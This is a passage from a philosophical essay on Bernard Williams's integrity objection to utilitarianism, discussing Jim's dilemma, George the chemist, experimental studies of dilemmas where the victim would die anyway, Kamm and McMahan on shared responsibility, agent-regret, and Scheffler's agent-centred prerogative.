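A utilitarian might also point out that in real life Jim would not know what the captain would do. Jim might doubt that the captain would keep his word, but this doubt alone would not make refusing the better choice, because if the captain killed the others anyway, refusing would have saved nobody. Jim might also suspect that the captain was bluffing and would let everyone go if he refused. If Jim trusted the captain's promise completely, refusing would lead to fewer expected deaths only if the chance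 of a bluff were above 95 per cent. If he thought there was only an even chance that the captain would keep his promise, the threshold would be 47.5 per cent. If the captain enjoyed playing with people, a utilitarian could find it very hard to judge whether a bluff was that likely.

Williams excluded such doubts by stipulation, but many people still find the case difficult. A utilitarian could explain this by the way we acquire our moral feelings. Killing people almost always makes things worse, so utilitarians have good reason to want everyone to feel a deep aversion to it. Someone with that aversion won't find it obvious that he should shoot an innocent man, even on the rare occasion when he should.

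I think these replies answer the complaint about obviousness, but not Williams's other complaint. On the utilitarian explanation, Jim hesitates because of an aversion that is useful in general but would lead him to the wrong choice here. Williams thought Jim was responding to a real reason not to shoot, even if it was not a strong enough one. He wanted Jim to try to understand his reaction before discounting it or including it in the utilitarian calculation.

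Jim would not have time to work out a theory of the value of life, and Williams doubted whether it would even be decent to do so in front of the prisoners. The presence of people about to die might simply move him to act, and Williams suspected that acting in this way, perhaps in some confusion, is very often a good thing.

### What separates Jim from George

Williams mentioned two questions that might help to explain why Jim's case differs from George's. The first is how far our objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. To the extent that it is, Jim has a reason to shoot, since nineteen fewer people will be killed. The second is how much it matters that the people at risk are real and in front of him, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Anyone George's research might harm is a stranger in a possible war. Jim can see both the people he would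 save and the person he would shoot, so their presence makes it harder for him either to refuse or to accept.

The prisoners' pleas are probably more important. If Jim refuses, each prisoner will certainly die. If he accepts and picks someone at random, each has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of living. They all have the same reason to want him to accept, and they are telling him so. By contrast, nobody who might be exposed to George's weapons has agreed to anything. The prisoners' consent may not be complete, since some are defiant and the man Jim picks might change his mind when he sees the gun. But if Jim refused out of respect for the prisoners' lives, he would be overriding what most of them want him to do.

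The man Jim shoots also loses very little by it, because Pedro would otherwise have shot him. The numbers are much more one-sided than in George's case. On the figures invented for George, taking the job reduced the expected harm from the research by a third, from 150 units to 100. If Jim accepts, the number of deaths falls by 95 per cent, and this reduction is not speculative.

Jim would have to do one terrible thing and could then go home and never kill anyone again, while George would have to go to the laboratory every morning. George's wife, who has to live with him, has some reason to care about his integrity, but Williams observed that the prisoners quite properly have no interest in Jim's.

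We can test how much these features matter by removing them. If the captain had only two prisoners, Jim would be shooting one person to save one other, and more of us would understand a refusal. If the prisoners shouted at him not to do the captain's work, Jim could no longer say that he was doing what they wanted. Suppose instead that the captain promises to release all twenty prisoners if Jim shoots a woman who is crossing the square. As before, one person dies if Jim shoots and twenty die if he refuses. But many people who would shoot the prisoner would not shoot this woman, who would otherwise have lived and has not asked Jim for anything.

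### When the victim would die anyway

Christensen and colleagues (2014) studied this difference in *Moral judgment reloaded* by giving 46 short dilemmas to 43 Spanish-speaking students, 30 women and 13 men. In each dilemma, the participant could save several people by doing something that would kill someone else. In 22 of them, the victim would have died anyway. For example, a helicopter with a technical fault will crash with everyone on board unless the participant throws a patient out. In the other 24, the victim would otherwise have lived, like the worker on the side track in the trolley problem. The students answered on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it").

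The average answer was 4.63 when the death was inevitable and 4.15 when it was avoidable. This difference of about half a point was very consistent, and statistically it was the clearest of the four effects the researchers tested. It was smaller when the participant had to do the harm directly, as Jim would, with the average rising from 3.89 for avoidable deaths to 4.25 for inevitable ones. When the participant only set off a process that led to the death, the average rose from 4.42 to 5.02.

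Jim would be using one prisoner's death as a means of saving the others, because the captain will release them only if Jim kills someone. People usually judge it worse to use a death as a means than to cause one as a side-effect. The students did so when the victim would otherwise have lived, with averages of 3.89 for means and 4.41 for side-effects. When the victim would have died anyway, the averages were 4.58 and 4.69, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that people object to using someone as a means mainly when it makes that person worse off.

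The inevitable and avoidable dilemmas were different stories, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. The students also said what they would do, which is not quite the same as saying what would be right. But other experiments had similar results. In *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) gave people 24 dilemmas in which they could rescue a group by killing one person, and asked how appropriate the killing would be. Whether the death was inevitable again affected their answers. Huebner, Hauser and Pettit reported five experiments in *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact*. Their participants found harm more permissible when it left the victim no worse off, though less so if it required direct physical contact.

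Behnke, Strobel and Armbruster (2020), in *When the killing has been done*, asked 1,004 people to judge and punish characters who had already killed someone. When choosing a punishment, participants who relied on intuition and obedience to authority paid particular attention to whether the victim's death had been avoidable. Those with more psychopathic traits were less concerned about avoidable killings.

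This suggests that most people are not simply counting deaths, though it doesn't establish that the victim's fate *ought* to matter. For a utilitarian, shooting the prisoner and shooting the woman with her shopping are equally good ways of reducing twenty deaths to one. But the prisoner loses almost nothing, while the woman loses the rest of her life. People who treat the two cases differently seem to be asking whether Jim could justify the shooting to the person he shoots.

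The results also support Williams's claim that the right answer is not obvious. Even when the victim was certain to die, the average answer was only a little above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

### Does the captain take the blame?

The philosopher Frances Kamm discussed Jim in "Responsibility and Collaboration", a chapter of her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). McMahan (2010) reports in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* that she accepted that many things help make it permissible for Jim to shoot, including the benefit to all the prisoners beforehand and the fact that the victim would be no worse off. But she was more interested in the fact that the idea of the killing comes from the captain.

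Kamm compared two versions of the story in which the prisoners have no chance to consent. In "Offer", the captain makes his proposal as before. In "Scan", Jim watches from a distance with an infallible brain scanner and learns that the captain will release nineteen prisoners if somebody else kills one first. Nobody asks him to do anything. Kamm thought that if Jim shot a prisoner in Scan, he would bear some of the responsibility for the death. In Offer he would be acting on the captain's behalf, and the captain would bear all of it. By responsibility she meant being to blame for the death and liable to criticism, punishment or a demand for compensation. She concluded that it was "more permissible" for Jim to kill in Offer, and therefore that collaborating with an evil man can be morally better than acting alone.

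Her other example was a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord. In her view, if it is permissible for the lawyer to act for the landlord, the landlord rather than the lawyer is to blame for the bad effects.

McMahan rejected the claims about both responsibility and permissibility. He pointed out that many cases fall between Offer and Scan. The captain might overhear Jim muttering about what the scanner has shown him, and make the offer only because of that. Or he might say within Jim's hearing that he would release the others if only someone would shoot one. In such cases it is hard to say who started the plan, and any rule that divided them precisely would look arbitrary. McMahan also imagined that Jim was a foreign spy who could not show himself. He thought that Jim would then be required to shoot, and that nobody could reasonably blame him for it, whether or not the captain made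 an offer.

In McMahan's best argument, Jim learns for certain from a cheaper scanner that the captain will release nineteen prisoners if someone kills one now. The scanner also shows that the captain would probably make an offer if Jim approached him, but that he is getting irritated and his terms will probably get worse. If Jim waits for an offer, he may have to kill two or more people to save the rest. On Kamm's view, Jim has some reason to wait, because with an offer he could save the prisoners without being responsible for a killing. That reason could be decisive if an offer were likely enough. McMahan found it hard to believe that Jim has any reason to take the risk.

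This seems right to me. A man who let the terms get worse so that someone else would carry the blame would be thinking about his own record when he should be thinking about the prisoners. McMahan also noted that people often talk themselves into doing harm by assigning the responsibility to someone else. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, some participants were reluctant to do what they believed would seriously harm an innocent person, but went on when the experimenters said that they themselves were responsible, not the participants.

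Pedro's case is a further difficulty for Kamm's view. Pedro is under the captain's command, so he acts on the captain's behalf even more clearly than Jim would, but few people would think this clears him of blame for shooting twenty people. If we excuse Jim and not Pedro, it is most likely because Jim's shot saves nineteen lives and Pedro's shots save none. McMahan made a similar point about the lawyer, who has no justification like Jim's for the eviction. He thought the lawyer acts wrongly and that his professional role merely excuses him.

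### What Pedro could do

McMahan also asked whether it matters that the threat comes from a person. Suppose Jim knows that twenty people will die unless he kills one of them, but doesn't know why. McMahan thought Jim could permissibly kill one if the cause were a natural event. Nobody thinks it more important to prevent natural harms than equal harms that come from wrongdoing, so killing one must also be permissible if the cause turns out to be the captain.

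Woodard thought the source of the threat does affect Jim's reasons, but he left aside what Jim should do in the end. He replaced Pedro with a runaway trolley that will kill all twenty people unless Jim first shoots one of them. This case would have suited Williams's purposes less well, even though Jim has the same control over his own actions. Woodard concluded that philosophers, by concentrating on Jim, had looked in the wrong place for his reason not to shoot.

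Woodard suggested that Pedro, unlike a trolley, could do something better than what he will do. We know for certain that he will shoot if Jim refuses, but only his own will prevents him from putting down the gun. The best thing Jim and Pedro could do between them is for neither to shoot anybody, and Jim's refusal would be his part in that. Woodard called this kind of reason "pattern-based" because it comes from the value of a whole pattern of actions that includes one's own.

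Acting on such reasons could be dangerous. Woodard's example was driving in Britain, where it might be better if everyone drove on the right, but one driver who switched alone would cause a disaster. He therefore thought that Jim must consider both what Pedro could do and what he would do. Jim has a reason to refuse, because refusing is part of the best pattern, and a reason to shoot, because Pedro won't do his part.

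I find this more convincing as an account of George than of Jim. The best pattern in George's case is for neither chemist to work on the weapons, and by refusing the job George does his part even if his rival does not. Many people who refuse to join in a bad practice seem to think this way. In Jim's case the idea explains why refusing has some appeal, but the reason it gives seems weak when Pedro is ready to shoot. The experimental evidence is also discouraging. Huebner, Hauser and Pettit found that people's judgments depended on whether a threat was mechanical, human or natural, but a mechanical threat made harming the victim less permissible. If Pedro's ability to choose gave Jim an extra reason not to shoot, one would expect the opposite.

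### Regret after acting for the best

Suppose Jim shoots a prisoner and the captain keeps his word. Nineteen people go home, and Jim has done what Williams thought was probably right. We would still be disturbed if Jim cheerfully returned to his botanical work.

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If I discover that two of my beliefs can't both be true and I give one up, I don't miss it, because I no longer think there was anything to be said for it. But if I can satisfy only one of two desires, the other may survive as regret for what I missed. Williams thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. Someone who has to break one obligation to keep another can be sure that he chose correctly and still feel the force of the one he broke. On this view, the moral objection to shooting an innocent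 man still stands after Jim decides to shoot.

In his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", Williams used the term "agent-regret" for a feeling that people can have only about their own actions. His example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who saw the accident would be sorry it happened, but the driver will feel something different because he hit the child. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by telling him he was not to blame, but they would think something was wrong with him if he accepted this too easily. He may want to do something for the family, even if he knows nothing he does could make up for their loss.

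Jim has more reason for this feeling than the driver, because he chose a man and shot him on purpose. It need not be remorse, which would imply that he should have refused. He might feel that he has to find out the man's name, or visit his widow and tell her how her husband died. McMahan thought the victim's relatives were owed compensation, though not by Jim. Jim could accept that he has no legal obligation to them and still think that he should be the one to visit the widow.

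Kamm also connected collaboration with regret. According to *Intricate Ethics*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she offered solutions to both Jim's case and George's and applied her findings to the question of when an agent's regret is appropriate. Even if she was right that all the blame for the death belongs to the captain, it would not follow that Jim has nothing to regret, since the lorry driver has something to regret although he is not to blame.

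Utilitarians can accommodate Jim's regret by saying that we should want people to feel terrible about killing, because anyone who could kill without distress would be more likely to do it again when it was not justified. Williams made a similar point about politicians in his 1978 essay "Politics and Moral Character", where he thought that only people who are reluctant to do morally disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they are unnecessary. But this is a reason for the rest of us to be glad that Jim feels regret. Jim regrets that he killed a man who had done nothing to deserve it, and he would still regret it if he knew that he would never hold a gun again.

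Jim would also have had regrets if he had refused. He would know that nineteen people had died whom he could have saved, and that they had begged him to accept the offer. He could truthfully tell their families that he had not killed anyone, but it is hard to imagine this comforting them, or Jim wanting to say it.

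## The prejudiced majority, and whether the agent's distress should count

A utilitarian who dislikes the conclusion that George should take the job, or that Jim should shoot, can appeal to the further effects of these acts. George might be miserable for years, Jim might never sleep properly again, and other people might follow their example in cases where doing so causes harm. If these effects are bad enough, utilitarianism could imply that both men should refuse, and it would no longer conflict with what many people think.

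Williams thought utilitarians were too ready to believe in convenient side-effects. In his 1976 paper on moral self-indulgence, he noticed the same habit in opponents who insist that giving in to hijackers can't do any good because hijackers never keep their promises. He called this "a cop-out". He thought both sides were looking for a consequentialist argument to support a feeling that did not come from thinking about consequences.

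### Guilt and bad examples

Suppose Jim shoots a prisoner and feels terrible afterwards because he believes he did wrong. If shooting was the best course leaving his feelings aside, a utilitarian has to say that this belief is mistaken, and that Jim would feel better if he reasoned properly. A utilitarian can admit that Jim may be unable to help his feelings and still want to discourage feelings that achieve nothing. Giving them a lot of weight would encourage them.

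The agent's feelings are also only one man's. If each of the nineteen released prisoners has thirty good years ahead, Jim's shot saves 570 years. If Jim has forty years left and guilt ruins every day of them, he loses 40. George's distress makes up more of what is at stake in his case, but on the figures invented earlier it came to 5 units, and accepting the job was still 54 units better.

The other effect is the bad example an act may set. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, emphasized how readily people conclude that they may do what others have done. Williams agreed that this happens but argued that it always involves a mistake. Suppose an act is the best thing for Ann to do, except that people who copy her will do harm. Their situations must differ from hers in some way that matters, or copying her would be best for them too, so anyone who copies her has overlooked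 that difference. A utilitarian should still count the harm when people are likely to follow the example, as they might follow a public figure like Thomas More. In Jim's case the effect is probably small, because hardly anyone will receive an offer like the captain's.

This argument does not cover every way in which one act can lead to others. A family that pays a ransom may encourage more kidnapping because the kidnappers learn that kidnapping is profitable. They aren't copying the family and haven't confused anything. The captain might likewise learn that he can get foreign visitors to take part in his executions, but a utilitarian has little reason to object if he releases nineteen people every time.

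### A harmless minority

In these replies, the agent's distress still counts a little in the calculation. Williams also argued that a strict utilitarian should not count it at all. His argument begins with the distress of a prejudiced majority.

A society contains a racial minority that does no particular harm and perhaps a little good. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they hate seeing these people, or even knowing they are there. Somebody proposes removing the minority in some way. Campaigns to change the majority's feelings would take a long time and probably fail.

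Williams gave no figures, so these are invented. The minority has 5,000 members, and each would lose the equivalent of four good years if removed. The majority has ten million members, and the minority's presence spoils about one day a year for each of them, or 0.003 units. The table covers ten years.

| | The minority stays | The majority removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's discomfort | −300,000 | 0 |
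| Harm to the minority | 0 | −20,000 |
| Loss of the minority's contribution | 0 | −5,000 |
| Total | −300,000 | −25,000 |

Removal produces a far better total. The total would still be better if each member of the minority lost forty good years, which is roughly what they might lose if they were killed. Half a million people who each lost three weeks a year would produce the same total, so the result doesn't depend on adding up trivial annoyances.

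A utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by refusing to count the majority's discomfort, and Williams thought there was a respectable reason to refuse. A thorough utilitarian would not have such feelings, or would try to discount them if he did. It seems unreasonable for him to give full weight to feelings in others that he would discount in himself. He could therefore adopt the principle of not counting distress that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

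The principle saves the minority, but it also applies to George:

1. If we leave George's feelings out, accepting the job is better by 59 units.
2. By utilitarian standards, then, his view that accepting would be wrong is irrational.
3. He would be distressed only because he holds that view.
4. So his distress counts for nothing, and accepting is still better by 59 units.

The same reasoning rules out counting Jim's guilt. A utilitarian who counts distress of this sort may have to approve of driving people from their homes because their neighbours can't stand them, but one who doesn't count it can no longer offer George's or Jim's misery as a reason for either man to refuse.

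Some distress would still count under the principle. People can be sure that they acted rightly and still have nightmares, as soldiers do after wars they believe in, and Jim might dream about the dead man's face whatever his views on right and wrong. George's wife thinks there is nothing particularly wrong with the research, so her unhappiness at living with a miserable husband would count in full. But these effects seem too small to make the repair work in either case.

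### Can a utilitarian count everything?

Classical utilitarians counted every pleasure and pain, whatever its source. They could keep doing so and reply that persecution causes many harms that are missing from the table. If the country has a million people in other minorities, and each loses a third of a good year over the decade through fear of being next, the total loss is more than 330,000 units, and removal becomes the worse option. Officials who have expelled one group may also find it easier to expel another, and taking part in persecution may make the majority crueller.

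In real societies this reply is probably correct nearly every time. But it makes the minority's safety depend on facts unrelated to what the majority proposes to do to it. On these figures, the minority is safe only if the country has other minorities whom its removal would frighten. Some of the harms of prejudice even count in favour of removal. If neighbours insult these people in the street every day, they lose less by being moved away.

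D. P. Dryer's critical notice of the book, *Utilitarianism, For and Against* (1975), raises a difficulty for the other option, leaving such feelings out. Smart wanted to call an attitude ill-founded if it led to less satisfaction overall. But the attitude itself produces satisfaction and dissatisfaction. If Smart discounts these because the attitude is ill-founded, he needs another way to show that it is ill-founded, and then he is no longer judging by satisfaction alone.

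In the case of the prejudiced majority, whether the wish to remove the minority is irrational depends on whether the majority's discomfort counts. If it counts, removal is best, so the wish is not irrational and there is no reason to exclude the discomfort. If it doesn't count, removal does more harm than good, so the wish is irrational, and that is a reason to exclude the discomfort. Both positions are consistent, and adding up well-being cannot decide between them because they differ on what to add. Williams first does the sum without the feelings, but a utilitarian could ask why they should be left out at that stage. The question makes no difference in George's and Jim's cases, because the utilitarian answer is the same whether or not their feelings count. The majority's feelings change the answer only because so many people have them, and it would be strange if a prejudice became reasonable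 once enough people shared it.

In 1977 the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a different rule, which excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Smart, who appealed to generalized benevolence, could say the same. Harsanyi's rule excludes the majority's wish to get rid of the minority but counts George's distress, since George wishes nobody ill.

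Harsanyi's rule is the most promising solution, but it handles wishes better than sensations. Imagine a citizen who wishes the minority no harm but feels sick whenever he sees one of its members. His discomfort is real, and goodwill towards him includes wanting it to stop. To exclude his discomfort as well, a utilitarian would have to judge feelings by what they are about, as most other people do. Most people can say that the majority feels contempt for people who have done nothing wrong, while George is horrified by what chemical weapons do to human bodies. Even if a utilitarian could say this too, it would restore only George's 5 units to the calculation.

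### Squeamishness

A blunter utilitarian will tell Jim that, with twenty people about to die, it would be self-indulgent squeamishness to refuse because the thought of shooting makes him ill. Williams recognized that this appeal is powerful and that people who aren't utilitarians can make it too.

Williams did not think that accusing Jim of squeamishness worked as an argument. Jim sees his feelings as expressing the thought that it would be wrong to shoot. Someone who calls him squeamish is inviting him to look at the situation as a utilitarian would, and to treat those feelings as unpleasant sensations like seasickness, without giving him a reason to. If Jim is not a utilitarian, he needs to know whether shooting would be wrong, and the accusation doesn't help him find out. If he is a utilitarian, he has already given his feelings almost no weight beside nineteen lives, so the accusation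 adds nothing.

The accusation can still be unnerving. Williams thought this was because we are at least partly not utilitarians, and our sense of what we can live with is part of our moral relation to the world. Someone who came to regard all such feelings as things that merely happened to him would lose his sense of who he was morally, and with it his integrity.

Some reluctance is squeamishness, though. A medical student who faints at her first operation does not think that surgery is wrong. One way to tell squeamishness from moral objection is to ask whether the person would mind if somebody else did it. Many people who eat meat could not kill a pig and are glad that others will. If Jim would simply be relieved to see another botanist take the gun, he probably doesn't believe that shooting would be wrong. George would hardly be relieved if a friend took the laboratory job in his place.

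Smart, who later wrote an essay called "Integrity and Squeamishness", had already explained in his contribution to the 1973 book why a utilitarian might distrust feelings like Jim's. He accepted that utilitarianism sometimes conflicts with common moral opinion, and was inclined to reject common opinion when it did. He suggested that feelings against utilitarianism might be left over from childhood moral training. But when he discussed a sheriff who could prevent a riot by framing an innocent man, he admitted that even in his most utilitarian moods he was unhappy with what his theory implied.

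The utilitarian's suspicion of feelings is apt in some cases. Williams mentioned the lapsed Catholic who no longer believes but still feels guilty when he misses Mass. Such a man wants to be rid of the guilt. George and Jim, however, stand by their feelings, and in general the utilitarian wants them to. He wants Jim to go on hating killing but to put this hatred aside in this one case. Williams doubted that people can do this whenever the utilitarian calculation requires it. Thinking in a certain way is part of being a certain kind of person, and someone who is always ready to set his affections aside does not have them wholeheartedly. If we want people to be generous, affectionate and resolute, we should expect them sometimes to do what utilitarianism forbids.

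Utilitarians often reply that a good person can do a wrong act. Williams asked what calling the act wrong would then achieve. Such a judgment usually implies that the person should have thought more carefully, or that we should bring up children to act differently. But this person thought as someone with his good qualities does, and we want children to have those qualities. The judgment would be of little use to him, though it could still be useful to people who arrange things in advance, since they might be able to make sure nobody like him has to face the choice.

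### Concern for one's own virtue

A charge of self-indulgence may also be about motives. Jim would be open to this charge if he refused in order to preserve his image of himself as a man who doesn't kill. Williams did not think refusing the utilitarian course was enough to show such a motive.

A man who dies doing what he takes to be his duty may be a fool, but it would be odd to call him self-indulgent, partly because he is the one who suffers for it. Vain people make sacrifices too, so a sacrifice doesn't rule out vanity, though it does make it less likely. The charge of self-indulgence is therefore harder to answer for Jim than for George. If George refused, he would stay poor and his children would suffer too, whereas nearly all the harm from Jim's refusal would fall on the prisoners.

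Thinking about virtue is not necessarily self-indulgent, either. Someone who doesn't know what to do might ask what a generous person would do and follow that example. Williams found this a distorted picture of moral thinking, but it isn't vain, because the generous person is imaginary. A self-indulgent person enjoys having expressed his own generosity, whereas a generous person may enjoy helping because of how things will be for the person she helps. Williams thought that her reasoning probably starts from something like "I want to help", and "I am generous" is not one of her premises.

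The words "not through me", which Glover associated with Solzhenitsyn, are harder to defend because they do refer to the speaker. Williams replied that they don't express a motive. Anyone who says them has some other reason for refusing, and we should judge him by that reason. He may be afraid of being contaminated, which can look like cowardice. He may be too proud to let other people manoeuvre him into anything, but pride alone would be a poor reason when innocent lives are at stake. Or he may hate killing, or chemical weapons, and refuse to let threats or inducements override that hatred. Williams admitted that it is not at all easy to tell which motive is at work, even in one's own case. So George might be wrong even if he sincerely said that he was thinking only of the weapons.

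Webber (2023) contrasts Williams's conception, on which integrity excludes a particular motive, with the idea that integrity is the coherence of a person's desires, attitudes and commitments. A person's motives can be coherent whether or not they include a wish to be coherent, so on this second conception George could care about his own integrity without undermining it. Ordinary life gives this some support. A man who has stopped drinking may refuse a glass of wine because he doesn't want to be the person he was when he drank. He is thinking about himself, but nobody would call him vain. Williams allowed that people may need some self-esteem to acquire and keep a virtue, but he made concern for one's own character sound more suspect than it often is.

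### Harris on responsibility and Piper on narcissism

Jim could have an excellent motive for refusing and still be responsible for deaths that he could have prevented. John Harris, a British philosopher who replied to Williams in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974), argued for this kind of responsibility in his *Survival Lottery*. Two patients, Y and Z, will die unless doctors kill a healthy person and give them his organs. If the doctors ought, on balance, to kill one person to save two, then they are responsible for two deaths when they refuse. They can't escape blame just by saying that they would have had to kill an innocent person, since Y and Z are asking whether they should do that.

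Jim could not answer this argument by pointing out that he had killed no one himself. But Harris makes responsibility depend on what a person ought to do, so his argument can't show what George ought to do. If George is right to refuse, the argument gives no reason to hold him responsible for his rival's research. Killing for organs is also much harder to accept than Jim's shot, since the healthy person, like the woman crossing the square, would otherwise have lived.

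Piper makes a more hostile criticism. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* interprets integrity, in Williams's sense, as seeing the world from the standpoint of one's own projects and acting on them without consulting universal principles. Piper thinks of morality as, roughly, the regulation of our actions and feelings by other people's legitimate requirements. Any morality will then sometimes conflict with what somebody is inclined to do, so Williams's complaint would apply to all of them, not just utilitarianism. Piper takes the complaint to be that morality does not always encourage us to indulge our inclinations, and calls this narcissism.

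That would be fair if George could say only that he would rather not take the job. But in *The Meaning of Integrity*, Marshall (2025) argues that Williams saw commitments as a person's own ethical judgments, and objected to a theory that tells people to disregard them when deciding what to do. Marshall quotes Williams's remark that the trouble with an egoist is not that he acts on his own desires, but that all of them are for things for himself. George's opposition to chemical weapons is his own, but it concerns the people who would be gassed. He might still conclude that he should take the job, but he would not have to begin by assuming that his convictions matter only as much as they would to an impartial stranger.

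Marshall's reading fits George's case better than it fits a commitment to one's own genius or to the pursuit of danger, which need not involve a judgment about right and wrong. A mountaineer who leaves three small children at home to attempt another winter ascent may be acting from his deepest commitments, and Piper's criticism would then be hard to answer.

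## The person asked to give up what their life is about

Williams drew a more general argument from George's decision about one job and Jim's about one shot. It concerns anyone who has built a life around a project and then finds that, by utilitarian standards, other people's projects have made it the wrong thing to pursue. Philosophers usually mean this argument when they speak of the integrity objection, though it takes up only a few pages. Williams called it "absurd" to demand that such a person just step aside from the project, but he did not explain what kind of absurdity he meant, and much of the disagreement about the objection is about that word.

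### How other people's projects settle the matter

Williams did not describe a particular person, so suppose that Nora has spent twenty years compiling a dictionary of a language with a few hundred elderly speakers. Finishing it is worth 100 units, counting her own satisfaction, the speakers' pleasure and the dictionary's use to scholars. She could instead teach bookkeeping at a college, which is worth 90 units after we subtract her grief at leaving the dictionary. Then ten more students enrol, each of whom would gain 2 units from her teaching. Teaching is now worth 110 units, so according to utilitarianism she ought to teach. If six of the ten change their minds, teaching is worth only 98 units, and she ought to stay with the dictionary.

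Williams's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A utilitarian aims at the best outcomes. This aim depends on people having other projects, because good outcomes consist largely of people succeeding in what they want to do.
2. These other projects can't all be selfish. People want to look after a friend, end an injustice or save a language, and their happiness depends partly on whether they succeed.
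3. None of these projects is itself the pursuit of happiness. People become happy by caring about something else, and those who care most deeply may be the happiest. Utilitarians should therefore be glad that people have commitments.
4. When a utilitarian decides what to do, she considers every satisfaction she can affect. Her own projects count, but only as one set among many.
5. Her decision therefore depends on other people's projects, to an extent that has no fixed limit. She must assist the harmless ones and frustrate the harmful ones.
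6. Other people's projects can thus make it right for her to abandon a commitment, even one on which she has built her life.
7. But her actions flow from her commitments, which she takes seriously as what her life is about. If she must drop them whenever the total requires it, she becomes "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and whatever decision has the best results.
8. This alienates her from her actions and from the convictions they come from. It is therefore an attack on her integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness.

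The first three steps are in utilitarian terms because Williams wanted to argue in those terms for as long as he could, to find where they broke down. When he suggested that committed people might be happier, he had in mind evidence any utilitarian would accept, such as a lower risk of breakdown or suicide. A utilitarian might resist the second step by refusing to count any project that concerns other people's happiness. But then a father's hopes for his daughter would not count towards his own happiness, and Williams thought this would leave a "vast hole" in human desire between selfish wants and general benevolence.

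In the fifth step, people with bad projects have as much influence as people with good ones. Suppose a local politician hates Nora's language and will close the village clinic unless she burns her notes. If the clinic is worth more than the dictionary, she should burn them. The politician would determine what she does with her life in the same way as the bookkeeping students, by changing what she can bring about. In a footnote, Williams wrote that Christians could understand humility as subservience to God, but in a secular setting any humility beyond an accurate view of oneself could only be subservience to other people and their projects.

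Still, everyone's duties depend to some extent on what other people want and do. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that it would be implausible to reject every morality that does not rest on "the accident of the agent's own projects". But Williams was defending only commitments, so Nora would have no complaint if she just did crosswords. The dispute is about the seventh step.

Some utilitarians will want to help Nora by giving her grief more weight, but Williams rejected this kind of help. He thought that once she is prepared to weigh her grief against the benefit to the students, "the argument in any serious case is over anyway". She is already treating the dictionary as a source of satisfaction that something else could replace, and giving her grief more weight only means that the college has to enrol more students to outweigh it.

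### The wrong answer

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had taught Williams at Oxford, took the cases of George and Jim as attempted counterexamples. On this reading, Williams argues that utilitarianism is false because it tells George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and at least one of these answers is wrong. This makes the objection simple but easy to resist, because a utilitarian can deny that either answer is wrong. Smart, for example, was inclined to side with his theory whenever it conflicted with common opinion.

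Williams disowned this reading in his 1995 replies to critics. Any resonance the stories had, he wrote, was "not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted readers to ask how the cases seemed to them and what, if anything, they wanted to do with the notion of integrity.

The 1973 essay mostly supports Williams, since he thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He thought the utilitarian was wrong about George, so Hare had some basis for his reading. But Williams reached that verdict at the end of his argument about projects and did not use it as a premise. The general argument doesn't require a verdict about Nora either. She might be right to go and teach bookkeeping, and Williams could still object to how a utilitarian would have her decide.

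### Too much to ask

Perhaps the demand is absurd because of the size of the sacrifice. Samuel Scheffler developed a version of this idea in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He observed that almost any moral view will require people to give up their projects if things get bad enough, so if Williams objected to that, only complete egoism would satisfy him. Scheffler thought the real trouble was that people naturally care about their projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value, while a consequentialist counts those projects only for what they add to the total. He proposed an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own projects extra weight. If Nora could count her dictionary at twice its impartial value, for example, she could go on with it unless teaching was worth more than 200 units.

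Marshall argues that Scheffler mistook a complaint about how people should think for a complaint about burdens. George would gain a good deal by taking the job. If he refuses, it is because he opposes the weapons, and it would be odd for him to ask first whether taking the job would burden him enough to justify an exemption.

Williams's text supports Marshall here. In 1973 Williams mentioned the question of how to limit our apparently boundless duty to improve the world. He called it a real question but said it could not be applied directly to cases like Jim's. Anyone who thinks the objection is about excessive demands has to explain why Williams set that subject aside just before making the objection.

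His 1976 essay "Persons, Character and Morality" gives the demands reading more support. In it he argued from ground projects, which give a person a reason to go on living. Any morality that guides action presupposes that people have some interest in the future, and for many people this interest comes from their ground projects. Williams concluded that at some point it becomes quite unreasonable for a man to give up, for the sake of the impartial good, something that is "a condition of his having any interest in being around". He directed this argument at Kantians too. They do better than utilitarians, because they don't require anyone to maximize anything, but they still expect impartial morality to take priority whenever it conflicts with a ground project.

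This argument is powerful, but it applies to few people. Williams acknowledged in the same essay that most of us have a network of projects and would have to lose all or most of them before life lost its meaning. Nora may have a sister, a garden and a choir, so she could be heartbroken about the dictionary and still want to live. George has a family he loves. The 1976 argument therefore can't replace the earlier one, which applies to anyone who has to abandon a serious commitment, however much else they have to live for.

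It also matters who judges the sacrifice. Williams's best-known example of a ground project in conflict with morality is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in order to paint. As Thomas explains, Williams held that even if the painter succeeds, the people he hurt will still have grounds for reproaching him. So it could be unreasonable to expect someone to give up a ground project and also reasonable for others to resent them for keeping it. The demands reading is most open to objection here, because it needs a limit on what morality may ask, and the people who lose out will want to know why the limit falls where it does. Elizabeth Ashford has replied that any plausible morality will ask people to set commitments aside in an emergency.

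The same essay contains a case in which nobody has to give up anything. A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Most moral theorists would let him save her. But if the thought that she is his wife is not enough to move him, and he also needs to think that morality allows husbands to make this choice, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". Marshall regards the case as another form of the integrity objection, which would mean the objection can't be about sacrifice. Venkatesh treats it as a related but separate point, since Williams aimed it at moral theory in general.

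### Can a utilitarian be committed to anything?

Venkatesh takes the absurdity to be psychological. In his view Williams was claiming that certain attitudes can't exist together in one mind:

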